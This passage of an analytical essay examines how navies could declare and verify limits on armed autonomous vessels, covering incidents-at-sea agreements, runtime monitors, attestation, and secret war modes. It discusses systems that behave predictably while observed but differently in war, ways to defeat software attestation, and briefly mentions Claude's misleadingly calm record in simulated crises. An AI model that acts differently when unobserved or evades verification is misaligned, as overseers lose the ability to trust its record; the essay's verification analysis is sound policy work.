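That last test is reliable only if the rival chooses the five days in advance. Over 60 days, an honest patrol has about a 62% chance of watching on at least five days in a row. A suspicious officer who noticed the run afterwards could easily mistake it for proof that the patrol had stopped intercepting, much as the Coast Guard's user saw a fault in two missing hours.

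Crises are too rare for such tests. If two navies have three serious confrontations a year, observing 37 would take more than 12 years, and the patrol's software will have changed many times by then. Routine encounters are more common, and a fleet of 20 identical vessels that each meet the rival twice a week would have 40 of them in a week. But these show how the vessels behave on routine days, and the navy could use different odds in a crisis.

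The rival could collect evidence faster by probing, but if the patrol is honest, the rival would lose about 37 over 37 probes and the patrol would lose about 259. The results could also mislead the rival. A patrol that expects a probe wants to intercept anyway, since it loses 4 by intercepting and 10 by watching. The patrol is tempted to break its promise on days when it expects nobody to come, so the rival needs to know what the patrol did on those days.

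The navy could provide this evidence by revealing each draw a week after making it. To show that it hadn't changed the record, it could publish a cryptographic seal every morning, a string of characters computed from that day's draw. Once the draw was revealed, anyone could repeat the computation and check that the strings matched. The navy would have to add a long random number to each draw before sealing it. Otherwise, since there are only two possible draws, a rival could compute both strings and see which one matched that day's seal.

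With daily disclosures, the rival could detect a 30% rate in about 37 days without sending any boats. Old draws would not help it predict new ones if the navy's random numbers were sound. But a seal only shows what the software drew, and a vessel whose software drew "intercept" might still have spent the day watching. So the rival would have to compare the disclosed draws with its own satellite pictures or radar tracks on at least some days.

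## What could a declared limit on machine behavior contain, and who could check it?

A rival with radar can see where a patrol vessel went, even if it can't see what the vessel's software decided. A navy could therefore declare limits that outsiders can observe, such as how close its vessels will come to a foreign warship, without disclosing what the vessels will do within those limits. Navies have made similar promises about crewed ships for decades.

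### Rules that crews already follow

The international collision rules apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. If two powered vessels are crossing and might collide, the vessel that has the other on its right must give way. The other vessel must hold its course and speed, because the captain giving way can't plan a safe turn without knowing where it will be.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed each other by bumping ships and making mock air attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after buzzing American ships, as Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

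The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes its main rules. Ships must not interfere with the other side's formations, simulate attacks on its ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights at their bridges. Aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side should usually give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the two sides meet every year to review the agreement.

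Some of these rules rely on an officer's judgment. Under the agreement, surveillance ships must "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). An experienced officer can apply that rule, but a rival would struggle to tell whether a machine had applied it properly. A declaration about machines would be easier to check if it gave a distance in meters.

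Incidents became rarer after 1972. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But Soviet warships were bumping American ones again in the 1980s, so Pedrozo (2012) overstates the change in writing that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct between the two navies for forty years. In February 1988, two Soviet warships reportedly bumped American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covered only the high seas, so the two governments could disagree about whether it applied there.

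The agreement may not deserve all the credit for the decline. Bahney and colleagues point out that it was a product of détente, when both governments wanted calmer relations. But the navies still met at close quarters. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean in support of rival allies. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, which suggests that both sides found them useful.

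In 2014, navies around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives crews a shared list of English phrases and colored flares, and advises them not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar (the kind that guides weapons) at another country's ships. The code isn't legally binding. An official quoted in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* conceded that anyone intent on causing trouble would still do so. That same year, China and the United States signed a memorandum that draws on the code, but Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ships several times.

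### A collision with nobody aboard

On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the jets dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one of them hit its propeller. The Americans had to bring it down in the sea. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reported that Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's "abrupt maneuvering". Russia also said the drone had violated airspace limits that Russia had announced for its war in Ukraine.

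Thomas Shugart argues in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighters would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines a military aircraft as a manned one, so its rules didn't protect the Reaper. A person was flying the drone by remote control, so it fell outside the rules because it had no crew aboard, not because it was autonomous.

Shugart's CNAS report says that confidence-building measures (steps such as notification or agreed conduct that lower the risk of unintended war) probably wouldn't have prevented the collision with the drone, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them. But extending the agreement to drones would have made it harder for Russia to argue that the fighters had broken no rule, and would have given the United States a regular meeting at which to complain.

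A rule may also restrain pilots less when the other aircraft has nobody aboard. When two ships risk colliding, both captains have crews in danger, so each has a reason to keep clear. The Black Sea collision nearly brought down both aircraft, according to the American general in charge, but only the Russian pilot could have died.

The rules for ships have the same gap. Under the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958), a warship must have a crew "under regular naval discipline". According to Shugart, the 2014 code excludes uncrewed warships, and the US-China memorandum appears to do so too. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge, but doesn't mention blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming its control link. It also states that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If that protection doesn't cover uncrewed vessels,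 China could argue that it broke no promise when it seized an American submersible two years later.

Existing rules may also require things that an uncrewed vessel can't do, such as keeping human lookouts. Shugart's list of collision rules that need changing includes those on lights, sound signals, distress signals and the responsibility of remote operators.

### An agreement for autonomous incidents

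In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet, especially at sea and in the air. Governments could also share information about deployments to disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre want it in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

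They also draw on prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onward. Warships and privateers at sea could not ask their governments for instructions, so prize law set out which ships they could attack, how to mark their own, and how to treat cargo and captured crews. An autonomous vessel that has lost contact with its commander is similarly unable to get instructions.

Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are those a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. A rule about which side vessels pass on works the same way, because a vessel that breaks it risks a collision. But a vessel that breaks a minimum-distance rule gets better pictures, so the other navy has to watch for violations.

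Another proposal is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show their degree of autonomy. The collision rules, in the copy published as Hartis' *COLREGS applicability and general definitions*, already let governments give warships additional signal lights. But a light that means "no human in control" is only a claim, unlike the missiles a fighter pilot reveals by tipping a wing. A navy has a reason to switch the light on while someone is steering by remote control if rivals keep farther away from autonomous vessels, or to leave it off on an autonomous vessel if rivals are more willing to seize one.

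Even a light used honestly could mislead. A vessel might steer itself but need permission to fire, or start firing on its own when it loses its radio link, and one light can't convey all that. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and outsiders know much less. They warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. A captain would learn less from a marking that means only "nobody aboard", but it would be harder to misread.

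States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarized zones, airline routes or waters that several countries claim. But the most dangerous places are usually the disputed ones, and a government that withdraws its machines from them might seem to weaken its claim. Shugart suggests a narrower restriction, under which either side in a crisis could announce areas where its uncrewed systems would operate unarmed.

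The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in June 1989 when they signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*. It allowed them to designate "special caution areas" where their forces would take extra care. It also restricted interference with each other's command networks, a rule that negotiators could adapt to the jamming of drones.

### Sorting what a rival can see

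In a 2024 CNAS report, Shugart separates what outsiders can check about an uncrewed system from what they can't. A rival can check the system's position, speed, lights and markings, and whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters. The rival can also compare the system's broadcasts with data from the rival's own radar, and can sometimes see whether the system is armed.

A rival can't easily check whether a person or a computer is in control, or what the system will do if someone attacks it or comes very close. Shugart adds less obvious things that are hard to check, such as who owns a drone that its maker has sold to many countries, how many small drones are in an area, and how a government will react to losing a drone.

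The invented declaration below covers one armed autonomous patrol vessel. The ratings apply Shugart's division to each clause.

| The vessel will... | Checkable? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a published patrol area | Yes | Radar and satellite pictures show its position |
| Broadcast its identity and position | Yes, mostly | A rival can compare the position with its own radar |
| Stay 1,000 meters from foreign warships unless they approach it | Yes | Radar tracks show the distance and who closed it |
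| Keep its gun facing forward and its fire-control radar off in routine encounters | Yes | Crews can see the gun and detect the radar |
| Show a blue light whenever it is steering itself | Only in part | Crews can see the light, but not who is steering |
| Stop and send a warning if it loses contact with its commander | Only in part | A rival can see it stop, but can't tell whether it lost contact |
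| Obey a human order to stop at any time | No | A demonstration shows only that it obeyed once |
| Fire only if fired upon | No | A rival learns the rule for certain only by attacking |
| Carry no nuclear weapons | No | Nothing visible would give them away |

The clause about firing matters most to a captain deciding whether to shoot, but it's one of the hardest to check, because encounters in which no one fires don't show what the autonomous vessel would do after a warning shot.

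The checkable clauses can still help because a breach gives some warning. If the vessel has kept its distance for a year, a captain who sees it cross the 1,000-meter line with its gun turning has a reason to prepare. But the warning is short, because at 15 meters per second (about 29 knots) the vessel covers the next 500 meters in 33 seconds. A missile or a large gun could also hit the captain's ship from well beyond 1,000 meters, so the clause would do more to prevent collisions and misunderstandings than to stop a deliberate attack.

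A numerical limit also needs a margin for error. With a published limit of 1,000 meters, a vessel that tries to stop exactly at the line could appear to be 100 meters inside it if its own measurements and a rival's are each off by 50 meters. The owner should program the vessel to stay at least 1,100 meters away but publish only the 1,000-meter limit.

### Trying the rules in a simulated crisis

Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider designed a tabletop exercise, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, to test several possible measures, from an American declaration to a broad agreement with China. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, which was set six years in the future. China was pushing into disputed waters and airspace, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft,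 ships and submersibles.

The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused to sign them, or signed and then ignored them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vessels to follow such rules anyway. He also said that a public declaration would put pressure on China, and that the American vessels would at least not add to the confusion.

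A simple calculation supports that last reason. Suppose two vessels nearly collide whenever at least one of them does something unexpected, and each does so in 2% of encounters. The risk is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%. If one navy makes its vessels fully predictable, the risk falls to 2%, even if the other navy doesn't do the same. This assumes that the other navy won't change its behavior, but it might push harder against vessels it knows will keep their distance, as the San Francisco protesters did with driverless taxis.

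Shugart concluded from the exercise, however, that the measures might be ineffective in severe crises, partly because both sides could want to send machines into danger instead of people. He calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since destroying a drone is less provocative than killing a crew. If he's right, a strict rule against risky behavior by drones could remove a fairly safe way for governments to confront each other. But in the RAND wargame described earlier, attacks on uncrewed craft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

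The players' support for the rules is only modest evidence that they would work. Shugart wrote the proposals and helped design the exercise and convene the players. The players were also experts discussing a fictional crisis, so they didn't face real losses.

### Keeping a complex controller inside the limits

A navy that publishes a declaration has to make sure its own vessels obey it. This is hard if a neural network steers them, because engineers can't test every situation the network might meet. They can instead add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately tested program that overrides the network when it is about to exceed set limits.

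Suppose the vessel must not cross the edge of its patrol area. Every second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a course and speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the vessel would end up if it followed that command until the next check and then made an emergency stop.
3. If the vessel would still be inside the area, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it wouldn't, a simple backup controller takes over, stops the vessel and turns it back.
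5. Once the vessel is safely away from the edge, the complex controller gets control back.

The monitor has to act while stopping is still possible. If the vessel moves at speed v, slows down at rate a, takes time t to react and may misjudge its position by e, the monitor must intervene at a distance of at least

d = v²/2a + vt + e

With v = 15 meters per second, a = 0.5 meters per second squared, t = 2 seconds and e = 20 meters, this is 225 + 30 + 20 = 275 meters. At 10 meters per second it is 140 meters, so a slower vessel can safely go closer to the edge. American F-16s have a similar system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot after the aircraft has pulled up.

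The engineers now need to show only that the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between them work, rather than predict everything the neural network might do. These three parts can be small enough to test thoroughly or even verify by mathematical proof. The vessel will stay inside the area even if the network chooses its patrol routes at random or receives frequent updates.

This guarantee depends on the vessel's sensors. An enemy could broadcast false satellite navigation signals, causing the monitor to register the vessel as inside its area when it has drifted out. Limits can also conflict, for example if the vessel can only avoid a fishing boat by leaving the area. The engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, and the declaration should include that decision.

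Monitors work best for limits on things a simple program can measure, such as position, speed or the direction of a gun. A rule like "fire only if fired upon" is much harder to monitor because the monitor would have to recognize incoming fire. If it used the same image-recognition software as the main controller, it would repeat that software's mistakes. A simpler monitor could keep the gun locked until a person releases it, but then the vessel might not be able to defend itself when it loses its radio link.

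A monitor gives its owner good evidence that the vessel will obey the declaration, but gives a rival almost none. The rival can't see whether the monitor is installed or switched on, or what limits it enforces. Even if the owner let foreign inspectors examine it, engineers could replace it the next day. Physical limits are more convincing because they take longer to change and outsiders can sometimes see them. If a vessel has no gun, no software change can make it fire one, though a rival might still suspect that a missile is hidden below deck.

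### Proving what the software does without showing it

A rival would need three kinds of evidence to rely on a vessel's software: that an approved program obeys the declared limits, that this program controls the vessel, and that nobody will replace it. The owner wants to provide this evidence without revealing how the vessel finds targets or chooses its routes. Several techniques could help, but each covers only part of the problem.

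The simplest approach is to show the rival only the monitor. If it contains little beyond the published limits, its code reveals much less than the neural network's would. Specialists from both sides could examine it together on a computer kept in a locked room. The rival's specialists would still learn exactly when the backup controller takes over, which could help their side manipulate the vessel's course.

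The owner could then publish a cryptographic seal of the approved program, as a navy could for its random draws. Inspectors could check a copy of the program taken from a vessel against the seal, but the seal alone would not show what the program does.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let the owner hide even the monitor's code. After an incident, for example, a navy could prove that the sealed program, given the sealed sensor records, would have ordered the vessel to turn left. Such proofs take far more computing power than running the program, so they suit a small monitor better than a large neural network. They also can't show that the sensor records are genuine.

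Remote attestation is meant to show a rival which program a vessel is running. A security chip on the vessel computes a cryptographic hash of the software when the computer starts. The rival sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. But the owner holds the chip and might extract its secret key. The owner could also run the approved program on one computer while another steers the vessel.

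Preventing that kind of cheating would require physical inspections. Suppose a navy has 20 vessels, 4 of which carry forbidden software, and inspectors choose 5 at random. The chance that they miss all 4 is

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 28%

so they have about a 72% chance of catching the navy, provided that they can recognize the software and that nobody removes it before they arrive. Old arms control treaties benefited from the fact that a missile silo takes months to build. A navy can install new software within minutes of the inspectors' departure, so it would have to combine inspections with attestation and tamper-evident seals on the steering and weapons.

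*Trust by Design*, a paper on military AI, calls for the United States and China to set up joint verification and procedures for notifying each other of incidents. Notification is much more realistic in the near term. Shugart reports that China tends to see verification as favoring the stronger side, and to want trust established before inspections rather than through them. The United States would probably also be reluctant to let Chinese engineers examine the wiring of its newest vessels.

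### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Civilian shipping is ahead of navies in setting rules for autonomous vessels. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code took effect on July 1 but is voluntary and applies to cargo ships. It requires these ships to be as safe as conventional ones. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains that an advanced draft covered both remotely operated and autonomous ships, including those with people aboard.

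In 2024, Shugart wrote that the IMO planned to have a binding version of the code in force by 2028. The IMO now expects to adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Navies could borrow from the code even though their patrol vessels aren't cargo ships, and their crews will meet more and more merchant ships that follow it.

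The American and Chinese militaries are at least talking, though Shugart had described China as often rebuffing American efforts to restore military contacts. They met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, for their annual session and their second maritime safety working group of the year. They reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Neither Chinese account mentions uncrewed systems.

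Shugart recommended that the United States start with a declaration of its own, applying the 2014 code and its agreements with China to uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It could make the declaration jointly with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, and then ask China for small amendments to the existing texts. It is unclear whether any government has made a declaration this specific. The 2023 political declaration on military AI, for instance, doesn't specify how close an uncrewed vessel will come to a foreign ship.

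## Can one system be readable in peace and unpredictable in war?

A navy might give its vessels two ways of behaving so that it can both reassure rivals and surprise them. The vessels would follow published rules in peacetime that any captain could learn, then switch in war to tactics that no rival had seen. Armed forces have long done something similar with radars, radios and jammers.

### Signals held back for war

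A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. The frequency of the pulses and the gaps between them form a pattern, which other countries' ships and aircraft record. If the radar changes to a pattern that isn't in an aircraft's library of recordings, the aircraft may not recognize the radar.

A war reserve mode is a way of operating equipment that a force keeps secret for use in war. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on electromagnetic spectrum operations, *JP 3-85*, applies the idea to sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. A mode qualifies if it will help in battle when opposing commanders don't know about it or misunderstand it, but they could exploit or neutralize it if they knew about it in advance. The Joint Chiefs' earlier manual, *Electronic Warfare* (2012), adds that forces deliberately save these modes for war or emergencies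 and seldom, if ever, use them beforehand.

American F-35 fighters may have met such a mode between February and May 2022, when they flew along NATO's eastern edge recording signals from air defenses in Ukraine and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, described an S-300 missile system that his jet failed to identify, although he knew from intelligence that it was there. He thought it was "potentially" using a war reserve mode that the Americans had not seen. The jet flagged the object, and troops updated and reloaded its data. NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system.

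Andrle was guessing about the cause, and he didn't say how long the update took. But the episode shows why a reserve mode loses value once someone records it. The F-35s never crossed the border or fired a weapon, so a force that uses a secret mode against one enemy may reveal it to countries that are only watching.

### New modes in the middle of a war

When engineers built a radar's modes into its circuits, a force had to fight with the modes it had already prepared. Software-defined equipment generates its signals with a program, so engineers can write new modes during a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this kind of change reprogramming and apply it to self-defense systems, offensive weapons and intelligence equipment.

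Reprogramming makes the loss of any one secret matter less, but the enemy can reprogram too. Suppose a navy starts a war with four unused modes, the enemy needs 10 days to counter each one, and the navy needs 30 days to write and test another. The four modes last 40 days, and a fifth, finished on day 30, covers the next 10. From day 50 on, the navy has an uncountered mode for only 10 days in every 30. It can shorten the gaps by writing modes faster or making each one harder to counter.

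An autonomous vessel's tactics are also software, so a navy could keep some of them in reserve. It is unclear whether any navy does. Reserve modes for signals are documented, but separate wartime behavior for a whole vessel is an extrapolation from them. An untried mode is also riskier in an armed vessel, which may sink the wrong ship, than in a radar, which may miss a target.

### When to show a hidden strength

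Keeping a capability secret has a political disadvantage, because a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine to deter attack but hasn't yet told anyone.

Their later article examines how governments handle this in long peacetime rivalries. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a state is more likely to show a secret capability if it could duplicate what the capability does, and if it doubts that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. A rough formula, which is not theirs, captures the tradeoff. Showing the capability is worthwhile if

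D > w × r × (1 − s) × V

where D is the political gain, w is the chance of war, r is the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure as a result, s is the share of the loss that the owner could make good by other means, and V is the capability's value in war. Let D = 2, w = 0.1, r = 0.5 and V = 100. If the owner has no substitute, showing the capability costs 5 and secrecy is better. If a substitute could make good 80% of the loss, the cost falls to 1 and the owner should show it. The cost is also 1 if there is no substitute but the rival has only a 10% chance of finding a countermeasure.

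Green and Long's main case is the American effort to hunt Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. The Soviet Union relied on these submarines to survive a nuclear attack and strike back. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* concludes that the United States had more success in tracking and targeting such forces than most analysts recognized. Revealing that success to Moscow might have made it more cautious, but it might also have helped Soviet engineers and captains evade tracking.

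Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, explains that the right choice about what to reveal kept changing, so both governments repeatedly had to reconsider it. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail fairly close to American shores. When the ranges grew, the submarines moved to protected "bastions" near home, partly because Western methods of hunting them were also improving.

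Holmes thinks a state can often reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. For example, a navy could demonstrate that its patrol vessels keep fighting when an enemy jams their radios, without explaining how they coordinate. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a partial disclosure can also lead rivals to spend money on defenses against something they don't fully understand. But a rival that only partly understands a vessel's war mode may assume the worst in a crisis.

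Software affects both of Green and Long's conditions. It makes a lost mode easier to replace, which favors showing the mode, but also helps the rival respond, which favors hiding it. If s rises to 0.8 and r rises to 1 in the formula, the loss is 2, which cancels the political gain.

### One vessel from peace to ceasefire

Consider an armed autonomous vessel that patrols a disputed strait. Its owner has declared that it will stay in a published area, keep at least 1,000 meters from foreign warships, and fire only if fired upon. It also has a war mode that the owner has never used in public.

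| Stage | What the vessel does | What a rival captain can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Follows the declared limits and uses its ordinary radar pattern | Its distance, its patrol area and its radar pattern |
| Crisis | Still follows the limits, but its owner may prepare the war mode | Whether it is keeping its distance, but not what software it is carrying |
| War | Takes random routes, changes its radar pattern, stops broadcasting and attacks enemy warships on sight | Very little from its peacetime record |
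| Ceasefire | Returns to the declared limits if it receives the order | Not whether the order has reached it |

The vessel is readable in peace, when a misunderstanding could start a war, and unpredictable in war, when the enemy is trying to sink it. Most of the difficulties lie in the two stages between. Real forces also change their behavior before the first shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that as a crisis escalates toward armed conflict, forces shift from coordinating access to the electromagnetic spectrum to seeking superiority in it.

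### Practice gives the mode away

Commanders need to practice with the war mode, and rivals' ships, aircraft and satellites may be watching when they do. If each exercise has a 5% chance of exposing the mode, the chance that it is still secret after 20 exercises is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Rivals can also gather stimulative intelligence by provoking the vessel into using its war mode. A vessel that enters this mode automatically when it detects an attack is especially exposed, because a convincing fake attack would make it reveal its wartime behavior. A rival that captures the vessel can also search its computer.

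The owner can require a human order before the vessel switches to its war mode, and can store that mode in encrypted form. But the order and the key then have to reach the vessel when the enemy is most likely to be jamming its radio. Loading the mode in port solves this only if the owner does it before the fighting starts.

A better defense is to choose a war mode that still works after the enemy has learned it. Suppose the drone in the earlier route example always takes B in peacetime, so the defender guards B. Switching to A as a wartime surprise gives the drone an 80% chance of survival if the secret has held, but only 10% if the defender has found out. The random mix of the two routes gives 45% either way. If q is the chance that the secret has held, the surprise is better only when

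0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.45, so q > 0.5

At a 5% risk per exercise, q falls below 0.5 after 14 exercises. Even a successful surprise may last only a few flights, so the owner should have the random mix ready to follow it.

### A mode nobody has tried

Hiding a war mode more carefully leaves a navy knowing less about how well it works. Holmes objects to extreme secrecy for this reason, citing Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske, who argued a century ago that only an expert user gets the most out of a fighting machine. A weapon that its crews have never used under realistic conditions might perform worse than they expect or not work at all.

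Simulation is the usual way to test a war mode without revealing it. F-35 pilots told Defense News that they wanted more simulators, partly to practice moves they don't want to reveal. A navy could run its vessels' war mode through thousands of simulated battles without transmitting any signals. But a simulator contains only what its designers know about the enemy, and the navy would still need to check the results at sea, where secrecy will limit the number of trials.

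The navy can learn more about the war mode by building it mostly from parts it uses every day. If the same software recognizes ships and avoids collisions in both modes, every ordinary patrol tests that software. The war mode might then change only the probability of taking each route, the radar pattern and the rules for attacking. Engineers would still have to test the parts together, because parts that work separately can fail when combined.

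Unusual modes can also endanger bystanders. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports one such collision. The US Coast Guard now advises testers to report any change of plan immediately and explain how they will manage the risks, especially when they turn off collision avoidance or other safety features. A navy testing its war mode among fishing boats would find this advice harder to follow, because it would not want to explain what it had changed.

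### What 200 quiet days can't show

A good record is normally evidence of a safe machine. Imagine a captain who thinks there is an 80% chance that the vessel always respects the 1,000-meter limit, and a 20% chance that it breaks the limit on 1 day in 100. A vessel of the careless kind would get through 200 days without a breach only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. After 200 clean days, the captain can therefore raise the 80% to

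0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.13) ≈ 97%

Now suppose the captain worries that the vessel will ignore the limit in its war mode. A vessel with a war mode that ignores the limit would still obey it on all 200 days, just like a vessel without one. So the captain has learned nothing about the war mode, and the estimate stays at 80%. In Payne's simulated crises, Claude's record in minor confrontations was similarly misleading.

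The owner could publish a few limits that hold in both modes, such as never attacking hospital ships and never leaving a certain region. A runtime monitor could enforce them, but the rival would mostly have to take this on trust.

Physical limits, such as a short-range gun or a small fuel tank, would hold in any mode. But they would make the vessel a weaker weapon, so a navy is unlikely to accept many of them just to reassure a rival.

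The peacetime record is still useful for judging peacetime encounters, which are by far the most common. A merchant captain mainly wants to know whether the vessel will give way today, and the record helps predict that only if the owner hasn't switched the vessel to its wartime mode.

### A switch that looks like an attack

A rival that detects the switch may conclude that war is about to start. Shugart, writing for CNAS, judges that the side that attacks effectively first in a modern naval war is likely to win, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo of missiles. Breaking Defense likewise notes that Chinese doctrine emphasizes the advantage of striking first. Neither source discusses mode switching, so the idea that a detected switch could prompt a rival to strike first is an inference, though a plausible one.

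Suppose a rival government thinks at the start of a crisis that there is a 10% chance of attack. It will lose 10 units if it waits and the attack comes, nothing if it waits and no attack comes, and 6 if it strikes first. Striking first is therefore better when the chance of attack exceeds 60%. The government then detects that the other navy's vessels have entered their war mode. A navy planning to attack would switch 90% of the time, but a navy with no such plan might also switch as a precaution.

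| Chance that a navy with no plan to attack switches anyway | Rival's estimate of an attack after seeing the switch | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | Strike first |
| 10% | 50% | Wait |
| 50% | 17% | Wait |

Switching to the war mode alarms rivals most when a navy almost never does it. A navy could reduce the alarm by switching often, with public notice, during exercises and minor crises. But that would also give rivals more chances to record the war mode, which is another reason to prefer one that doesn't depend on secrecy.

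A more effective war mode can make the crisis worse. If the rival would lose 15 instead of 10 by waiting and being attacked, striking first becomes the better choice when p, the chance of attack, exceeds 6/15 = 0.4. A rival that puts that chance at 50% would then strike instead of waiting. The owner is under pressure too, since an enemy could destroy its vessels while they still follow the peacetime rules.

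Switching secretly avoids alarming the rival if it doesn't notice. The rival can't see software change, but it may notice vessels that stop broadcasting or leave their usual stations. If it learns of a secret switch from a spy, it will probably be more suspicious than if the owner had announced it. A rival that knows secret switches are possible also has to allow for one in every encounter.

The owner could instead publish the trigger, for example by promising that its vessels will enter war mode only after an armed attack on its forces. A rival that doesn't plan to attack then has less to fear from the mode, as long as it believes the promise. But the owner gives up the advantage of firing first, and if a machine judges whether an attack has happened, one vessel's sensor error could switch the whole fleet to war mode. A single vessel might defend itself automatically, but a person should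 confirm the attack before the others switch.

### The vessel that missed the ceasefire

Governments can agree to a ceasefire within hours, but the order still has to reach every vessel. In Leys's imagined case, a submersible that never received the order sinks a cruiser during a ceasefire.

The risk grows with the size of the fleet. If 20 vessels are at sea and each has a 50% chance of receiving a message on any given day, the chance that at least one has still not heard after a week is

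1 − (1 − 0.5⁷)²⁰ ≈ 15%

The owner can reduce this danger by making the war mode expire. Each message from headquarters would renew it for, say, seven days. A vessel that received no message for that long would stop attacking, even if its commanders were still at war. It would need only a reliable clock and would not have to determine whether the war was over, which it could easily get wrong. The Hague Convention's one-hour limit on free-floating mines follows the same principle.

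The military drawback of an expiry date is that a vessel cut off from messages could become passive during the war. With a seven-day limit, the chance that a vessel will lapse after any given message is 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%. A three-day limit shortens the danger after a ceasefire but raises that chance to 12.5%. An enemy that learned the limit could also try to jam the vessels for that long and then attack them while they were passive. The owner would therefore want to keep the limit secret during the war and disclose it in the ceasefire talks, so that both sides could keep their ships away from areas where vessels might still be fighting.

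The lapsed vessel also has to signal its condition. It could surface, turn on its lights and broadcast its position. This would be similar to CNAS's recommendation for mechanisms to indicate that an owner has lost control of an uncrewed system. But an enemy captain who had been fighting such vessels the day before might still shoot at it.

After the vessel returns to its old rules, the rival still has a record of its war mode and can prepare for it, so the owner needs a new one. The rival also knows how quickly the vessel can abandon its declared limits, and may be slower to rely on them.

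### Rules that either side can suspend

Shugart's proposals for CNAS effectively build two modes into the rules. In a unilateral declaration, the United States would reserve the right to suspend the rules at any time and return to the existing agreements. A modest agreement with China would let either side suspend it. A broader agreement would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems for as long as it needed, but the promise never to put nuclear weapons on them would still apply.

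This clause makes agreement much easier because governments can accept peacetime rules for their vessels without deciding how those vessels would behave in a war. It may also be more honest than a permanent promise, since Shugart expects that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a severe crisis anyway. A side that openly suspends the rules under the clause does not breach them, and a breach in a crisis could give the other side a reason to escalate.

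But the clause lets the rules lapse when they matter most. Suppose that 95 of every 100 encounters happen in quiet times and 5 in a crisis, and that each crisis encounter is 50 times as likely to lead to war. Rules that lapse in every crisis then apply to 95% of encounters but only

95 / (95 + 5 × 50) ≈ 28%

of the danger. Shugart's answer is that peacetime rules may prevent some crises from starting. If he's right, the 28% understates their value, but they still offer little protection once a crisis has begun.

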